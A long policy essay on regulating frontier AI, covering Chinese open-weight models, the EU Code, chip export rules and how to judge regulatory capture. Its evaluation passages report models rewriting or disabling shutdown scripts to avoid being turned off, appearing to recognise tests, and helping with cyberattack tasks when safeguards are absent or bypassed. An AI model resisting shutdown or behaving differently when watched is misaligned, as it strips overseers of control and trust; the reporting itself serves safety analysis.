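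China has its own rules for generative AI, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* notes that they mostly bind providers, though since September 2025 users must also label AI-generated content they publish online. The generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and require a security assessment for those that could influence public opinion. They mainly regulate content and data, and do little to control what people abroad do with a downloaded model.

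Several Chinese developers have nevertheless begun to use outside evaluators. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test its V4 Pro model. Z.ai worked with Concordia AI in September, and Tencent used two other firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. This is some evidence that developers do some safety work even when no foreign regulator forces them to. But Concordia AI published its results in late November for a version that DeepSeek had released in August, whereas the EU's Code normally requires external evaluation before release.

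Beijing might eventually restrict open-weight models itself. In June, its commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* also describes an expert panel's proposal under which basic open-source tools would only need to be registered, more advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China or go unreleased. Such a system could keep the most dangerous Chinese models off the internet, even if Beijing's main purpose was to protect its technology.

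Signals since then have been mixed. In July, President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness", and two days later Alibaba said its Qwen-3.8 model would be open-source, after keeping the previous version closed. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, warns that Xi's phrase is a broad political slogan and may not refer specifically to open models. In November, the Chinese government warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

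### How far behind the open models are, and how well guarded

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's average of four months is at the low end of that range. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate and describes a joint test of two Chinese open-weight models by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

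The institutes first asked the models to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. They then simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser weaknesses | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Weaknesses that gave the model full control | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
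| Average steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A real attack would be harder because the simulation had no active defenders, but AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies if somebody gave it initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the test doesn't show how well those safeguards would have worked.

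Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model's behavior with and without external guardrails, such as those on the version that DeepSeek hosts for customers. The model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When attackers adapted their methods to get around the model's training, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails.

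DeepSeek chose and paid the evaluator, Concordia AI, though Concordia says that it agreed its fee in advance and that DeepSeek couldn't change the findings. Fangcun AI, which says it took no money from DeepSeek, found a similar weakness in a newer model, V4.1 Flash. It disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Both evaluators found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so the models may behave differently in normal use.

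Safeguards on the leading models prevent some misuse even if open models catch up within months. Suppose criminals try to misuse a new capability ten times a month for two years, and the safeguards stop nine in ten attempts until an open model without safeguards catches up and every criminal switches to it. If that takes four months, the safeguards stop 36 of the 240 attempts, and if it takes seven, they stop 63. Defenders also have those months to fix weaknesses found with the leading models.

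### The case for open weights

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, correct the model or take it back. Somebody who removes the model's refusals usually won't take on the developer's legal duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing refusals takes far less. A safety floor for open-weight models therefore has to rely mostly on measures taken before release, such as testing a version without refusals or filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

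Open-weight developers argue that openness makes AI safer. In a 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that more people can examine an open model and that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that governments and large companies could use open models to defend against criminals who had the same models, because they have far more computing power. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

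Defenders use open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. A company under attack may need a model that it can run on its own machines and that won't refuse to analyse the attack.

The argument about outside scrutiny also has some support. Li Xiaojian, who runs Fangcun AI, says researchers have limited access to the internal workings of closed models and can examine open ones more thoroughly, according to *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. However, Fangcun AI and Concordia AI both tested DeepSeek's models through its online service, which they could also have done with a closed model.

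In 2023 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, argued that the AI Act should regulate products and leave the underlying models alone. Companies selling those products would then demand safe models from their suppliers, and a developer wouldn't have to answer for every use of its weights. But in Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule on the final product can lead the developer to do less safety work. A product rule also wouldn't stop someone who uses the weights privately to plan an attack. Mistral has since signed the Code, so an open-weight developer can evidently accept safety commitments.

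Perhaps the best argument for releasing a particular model's weights is that the model adds little to what is already available. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was less dangerous than the strongest open-weight models in all five areas it tested, so withholding it would have denied attackers very little. But the first developer to release a dangerous capability openly can't use this argument, and its release makes the argument available to every later developer. A law could be strictest with models more capable than any whose weights are already public.

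### Denying access to a market

The European Commission can order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes. In the example, an unbound rival that skips safeguards keeps 105 of its 120 in sales, and would keep 90 if it complied. If the Commission would shut it out of Europe for skipping them, the rival would do better to comply if it made more than 12.5% of its sales there. If it expected the Commission to act only half the time, the threshold would rise to 25%. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe would lose no sales from such an order.

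Chinese developers want European customers. Mint's *Chinese AI is a risk for Europe. So is shunning it* argued in January 2026 that they would seek profits abroad after a very hard year at home, most likely in Europe, because America was increasingly closed to them and the global south was poorer. But excluding them would also hurt European companies that want a cheap alternative to American models.

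Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, thinks bans matter less than making compliance convenient. If developers could reuse the EU's tests and documents in other countries, it might be cheaper to meet the European standard everywhere than to prepare a different set for each regulator. Christoph also counts procurement budgets as part of the EU's leverage. A ministry or public hospital could refuse to buy AI from any company without an external evaluation, including a local firm that runs an open model for it. He expects this to work best in countries that import AI, since countries with their own AI industries may prefer domestic standards.

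### Duties for the companies that host open models

Most people can't run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as ten Nvidia H200 chips have. Many users therefore reach such models through a cloud company, which is easier to regulate than a developer in Beijing. In the week after its release, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) through a single American platform, OpenRouter, according to Fangcun AI.

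A law could require large hosts to run guardrails on the models they offer and to check that somebody has tested each one. Concordia AI's results suggest this would help, though determined attackers would still sometimes get through. SB 53 and Article 55 put their duties on developers, so legislators would probably need a new law for hosts. It should have a size threshold, or a small hosting company could end up paying for safety work that a wealthy developer had skipped. Such a law wouldn't reach criminals who rent their own chips, or smaller models that fit on a few machines.

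### Restricting chips

The US government has more direct control over the chips that Chinese developers need. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting large amounts of computing power on advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

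By that measure, the limit is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit applies to the combined chips in linked data centres, so a company couldn't get around it by splitting a training run between sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies.

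The rule may not survive a court challenge. The department had previously said its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law on remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American policy on chip sales has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

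Chip controls could lengthen the leaders' head start and give them more time for testing. But they don't reward a follower for caution, because a Chinese developer that adopted every safeguard in the EU's Code would face the same limit as one that adopted none. They also raise costs for the leaders' rivals more directly than any safety law discussed so far. The department could offer licences to companies that passed a safety evaluation, but it would then have to trust evidence from companies it considers a security risk.

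### Agreements between governments

A treaty could in principle bind both developers in the example and take them to 90 each, but the United States and China are still far from signing one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that, by China's account, they would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

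In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If they did, developers in both countries might at least start to measure the same risks in the same way. But neither government mentioned the talks in its statement after that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, dnoticias.pt reports.

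An incident channel also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The United States has no federal law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents, so a federal mandate could make the channel easier to implement.

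According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections, hoping that a weakened President Trump will be more willing to agree. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. China isn't a member of the G7, so an agreement there could bind the leading American developers and Mistral but leave out the Chinese developers closest behind them.

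## How to tell regulatory capture from regulation in the public interest

Critics have used the phrase "regulatory capture" for both strict rules that could shut out rivals and weak rules that let leading companies carry on as before. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how industry interests can also complain of capture to oppose regulation. An accusation of capture therefore needs as much evidence as any other lobbying claim.

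### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a rule should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

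One possible test is that a frontier AI safety rule serves the public interest if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs its compliance costs, the delays it causes and the competition it reduces. A critic could reply that the estimate of harm is too high, or that the test ignores civil liberties. But if the public interest were defined as whatever safety advocates want, no evidence could show that a rule they wanted was against the public interest.

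Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could look for the public interest in the statutes Congress has passed. This test works well for judging an agency. If the EU's AI Office ignored a risk it must police under the AI Act, anyone could compare its conduct with the Act. The test doesn't help when companies are accused of shaping the statute itself, as some critics say they did with SB 53.

Motive alone doesn't satisfy the third part. Carpenter and Moss give the example of neighbours who hear a father and son arguing bitterly, days before somebody murders the father. The police should look into the son, but the argument alone wouldn't justify convicting him.

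Scholars have often quoted a letter from 1892 as proof of regulatory capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He expected the commission that supervised the railways to satisfy the public while doing very little, and to favour the railways more as it got older. But the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted. A leaked email in which an AI executive called a safety law good for business would have the same weakness.

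Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out for decades, probably comes closest in the United States, though they think the proof is incomplete even there. They admit that their approach may miss some real capture, but they consider false diagnoses far more common.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach, identifying 249 cases of 27 patterns of capture in 100 articles. Such a count can show how often companies try to influence policy, but not whether each attempt changed a law for the worse.

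### How much capture would justify repeal

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement, and weak if the rule still does more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this as a sum. In a simple version, capture is strong if

*B* − *K* − *C* < 0

where *B* is the benefit of the rule, *K* is its cost and *C* is the value lost through capture. Suppose a safety law would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 40. If lobbying reduces its value by 20, the law is still worth 40, and legislators should repair it. If lobbying reduces its value by 70, the public loses 10.

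The R Street Institute cites the risk of capture as a reason to prefer private governance, in which competing organisations write rules and lose business if their assurances prove unreliable. That argument holds only if capture is strong, or if private rules work better than a weakly captured law. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as an example of private governance, but they are a poor example because they contributed to the financial crisis.

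Repeal is an especially poor remedy for what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken regulation. If companies have lobbied to remove a safeguard, abolishing the rest of the law gives them more of what they wanted.

### Why support and sincerity settle so little

A company's support for a safety law is weak evidence of capture, because the company may support the law because it is good, because it hurts rivals or because the alternative is worse. Conduct that differs more between captured laws and other laws is better evidence. As an invented example, suppose that companies have captured half of all safety laws, and that they support 90% of the captured laws and 80% of the others. Knowing that they support a particular law then raises the probability that it is captured only from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that, for 80% of the captured laws and 30% of the others,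 they oppose amendments that would improve safety at their expense. Knowing that they oppose such an amendment would raise the probability from 50% to 73%.

Looking for firms that gain from a rule has a similar problem. Bartel and Thomas found that workplace and pollution rules gave some large firms an advantage, and called the rules predatory. Carpenter and Moss object that a statistical association can't show why legislators or agencies acted. They quote the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some.

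A rule can protect established firms without being the result of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of broadcasting frequencies, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. According to Moss and Carpenter, a closer study found essentially no evidence that the stations had tried to exert improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

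A legislator can vote for an AI law that results from capture without being bribed, and while sincerely believing that the law serves the public. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who have absorbed an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they think its agenda serves the public. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture if companies deliberately shaped those beliefs for their own benefit and the public suffered.

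Capture is harder to identify when a company sincerely believes in the rule it supports. Carpenter and Moss require the industry to push policy away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". On a strict reading, a company that honestly mistook a harmful rule for a good one wouldn't have captured anything, though the rule would do just as much damage. But people in the same company can have different motives. A safety team may believe in compulsory audits while the lobbyists choose a threshold that burdens a competitor. Examining who asked for each provision is therefore more useful than asking whether an executive really worries about AI.

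### Why AI safety rules might be easy to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he describes as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* cites him for three features that make AI and other high-tech industries vulnerable to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources.

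The R Street Institute explains how officials' limited knowledge of AI could help the leading developers. Officials who need industry experts to explain the technology may also let them influence how the law classifies developers, and the experts can favour definitions that put the burden on others. Large companies have already paid to organise politically, while entrepreneurs who haven't yet started a company have no lobbyists.

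According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf warns that captured rules could entrench the leading companies, stifle competition and create unjust barriers that harm smaller developers and the public. The charge of injustice goes beyond the usual complaint about inefficiency. If a useless requirement drives a small developer out of business, its owners lose their livelihood without making anyone safer, and their customers may have to pay a leading company more.

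Metcalf recommends caution, but he doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. He reviews several proposals for reducing the risk and, according to the summary, finds them insufficient or poorly developed.

His argument is a good reason to examine AI safety laws closely, but it can't show that companies have captured a particular one. The same features make it hard to rely on companies to regulate themselves, since outsiders can't easily check their work. Moss and Carpenter describe an analysis by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which regulators of a complex industry pursue the public interest but seem to favour companies because they depend on them for information. The resulting regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

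Regulation can also narrow the gap in knowledge. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as a case where the information it produces outweighs the problem McCarty describes. Compulsory tests and incident reports could do something similar for AI, if the regulator has staff who can understand them.

### Six things that outsiders can check

The standard of proof is hard to apply directly, because nobody can observe intent and people disagree about the public interest. These six questions are easier to answer:

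1. Who is exempt?
2. Does the rule require its backers to do more than they already do?
3. Do the backers accept amendments that cost them money?
4. Who writes the standards and carries out the audits?
5. Did independent experts want the rule before the industry did?
6. Did fewer new developers enter the market afterwards?

Some answers that suggest one kind of capture are evidence against the other. For example, a law that exempts almost nobody may be an attempt to burden small rivals, but exempting nearly everyone may make it too weak to matter.

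The third question is the most useful for judging intent, but only if the amendment would improve safety, since a company can reasonably reject an expensive amendment that wouldn't. The fourth question matters for the future as well as the past, because companies that control the standards can change the law's effect without legislators' approval.

Support from advocates outside industry is good evidence that a rule serves the public interest if it came before industry's own support, although those advocates can have industry funding or ties. On frontier AI, advocates and industry have worked together from early on. The July 2023 white paper that introduced the term "frontier" AI had contributors from universities, think tanks and industry, according to a Lawfare article by some of its co-authors.

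A fall in entry would also be ambiguous, because chips might have become more expensive or the law might have kept out dangerous models, as it should. As a starting point for comparison, R Street reports that five or six companies had taken turns at the frontier, with about ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. A sharp reversal of these trends after a law took effect would at least deserve an explanation, as would a cluster of companies that kept their revenue just below $500 million.

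### Applying the questions

One of the four measures in the table is a proposal that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw a licence and would make sure developers met safety standards.

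Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) reports that the other two witnesses disagreed about a new agency. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, went further than Altman and wanted both a cabinet-level organisation and an international agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

| | SB 53 | The Code | Altman's licence | Ceiling preemption |
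|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less, from the main duties | Nobody with a model in the class, though small firms may write shorter reports | Anyone below an unspecified level of capability | Every developer, from stricter state laws in the areas covered |
| More than backers already do? | Little, but it makes their promises enforceable | Probably somewhat. Missing: a comparison of practice before and after | Yes, since developers didn't need a licence | Depends on the federal rules that come with it |
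| Do backers accept costly amendments? | Missing: who wanted the planned audits removed | Mixed. Companies resisted some duties, then signed | Never tested | Missing: how companies responded to the proposal for a floor |
| Who writes standards and audits? | Each developer writes its framework, with no compulsory audit | Independent experts wrote it, and developers set their own risk limits | A new federal agency | Congress and federal officials, with states unable to go further |
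| Did independent experts want it first? | Partly. It drew on the report of a state working group | Independent experts led the drafting, with privileged access for developers | Unclear. Marcus supported an agency at the same hearing | Missing: evidence that they did |
| Did entry fall afterwards? | Missing, after 11 months in force | Missing | Never became law | Not yet law |

SB 53 does not look much like an attempt to exclude small rivals. It is more plausible that companies used their influence to weaken the law, given their opposition to SB 1047. But anyone alleging this would have to show that SB 1047 would have served the public better, and that the companies' opposition explains much of why SB 53 was weaker. Governor Newsom had his own reasons, and independent experts also wanted regulation to focus on large companies. In June 2025, before SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025)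 published a proposal to aim frontier rules at large developers rather than at particular models or uses.

The Code's history is better documented. Google and Microsoft made matching requests on discrimination, and the third draft granted them, which is good evidence of intent, action and a shift in policy. It doesn't prove that lobbying caused the shift, because the drafters gave a different reason. Somebody would also have to show that the change harmed the public.

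A licence would give officials more power to exclude newcomers than any of the other measures. But nobody enacted Altman's proposal, so there was no policy shift to explain. His later conduct also fits poorly with a plan to protect OpenAI's market. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 he urged senators to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long", testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. OpenAI had more revenue to protect by then, so if it had wanted a licence to keep out rivals, it should have pressed harder for one.

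Ceiling preemption most closely resembles the weakening capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. They mention two federal agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws didn't apply to national banks and federal savings institutions. But they think deregulation by a legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can hold legislators to account.

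### Safeguards, and what they cost

Moss and Carpenter think regulators already resist capture better than many people suppose, with help from courts, journalists and rules that let the public comment on proposals. More protection is worth adding only if it saves more than it costs. In the earlier example, where capture reduced a law's value by 20, a safeguard that halved that loss would be worth adding if it cost less than 10.

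The most obvious safeguard is a regulator with its own experts. Expanding the AI Office's evaluation unit from 36 people to the 100 that the Code's drafters wanted for safety work would cost €12.8 million a year at €200,000 per person, which is small next to the fines they could support. Recruitment is harder than funding, since many of the best candidates work for AI companies and may hope to return. A compulsory waiting period before returning would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also deter some candidates from joining.

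A government might also have to choose between expertise and enforcement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes a British dispute over whether the AI Security Institute should become a regulator. The institute has the technical knowledge, but some people fear that regulatory powers would make it harder to work with companies on safety research. A separate regulator could avoid this problem, but the two bodies would need many of the same scarce experts.

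Kwak suggests assigning someone inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view. This is cheap and directly addresses cultural capture, but colleagues can easily learn to ignore a person whose job is to disagree.

Auditors need to be independent of the developers they audit. A regulator could assign them and pay them from a levy on developers, so that a lenient auditor wouldn't win more business. It could also bar people from auditing a developer they had recently worked for. But every such restriction shrinks a small pool of qualified people, and an auditor new to a company will need longer to understand its systems.

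Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, prevent a bad rule from surviving through neglect. They also give companies another chance to lobby, and a company that dislikes the law only has to block its renewal. A legislature worried about capture that weakens regulation could therefore make the safety duties permanent and put an expiry date only on the preemption. Blocking renewal would then return powers to the states and leave developers' duties in place. The June draft would have ended both the duties and the preemption after three years.

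Officials could disclose their meetings with companies and publish the companies' written requests and each draft of a rule. The successive drafts of the EU's Code helped outsiders see which requests had succeeded. Full publication could expose security weaknesses, so officials would need to redact or delay some documents. Some lobbying would probably move to unrecorded dinners and phone calls.

Publishing requests does little for groups that can't afford to answer them. A government could pay consumer groups, academics and small developers to take part, and give them the same access to drafters as the leading companies. Moss and Carpenter also list programmes that represent consumers inside the regulatory process, and a role for state and local officials in federal rulemaking. These measures take time and money, and whoever selects the groups can choose friendly ones. The groups may also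 have their own interests. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and other organisations, like companies, can twist a rule at the public's expense.

Their book also suggests that the White House office that reviews federal regulations examine cases where an agency has failed to act. That could expose capture that weakens regulation, since the result is often that a rule is never issued. But the office answers to the president, and the current White House has opposed state AI safety bills, so the review might add political pressure rather than independent scrutiny.

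A regulator strong enough to resist companies could also abuse its power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that such a regulator could use safety reports to spy on what companies can do, force them to help intelligence services or punish those that had fallen out of political favour. A narrower power would limit the damage. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registration regimes for frontier models. With a register, a government could find out who is building these models without being able to decide who may compete. If officials need the power to block a release, they should have to give written reasons that a developer can challenge in court, though rich companies could use those challenges to delay rules they dislike.
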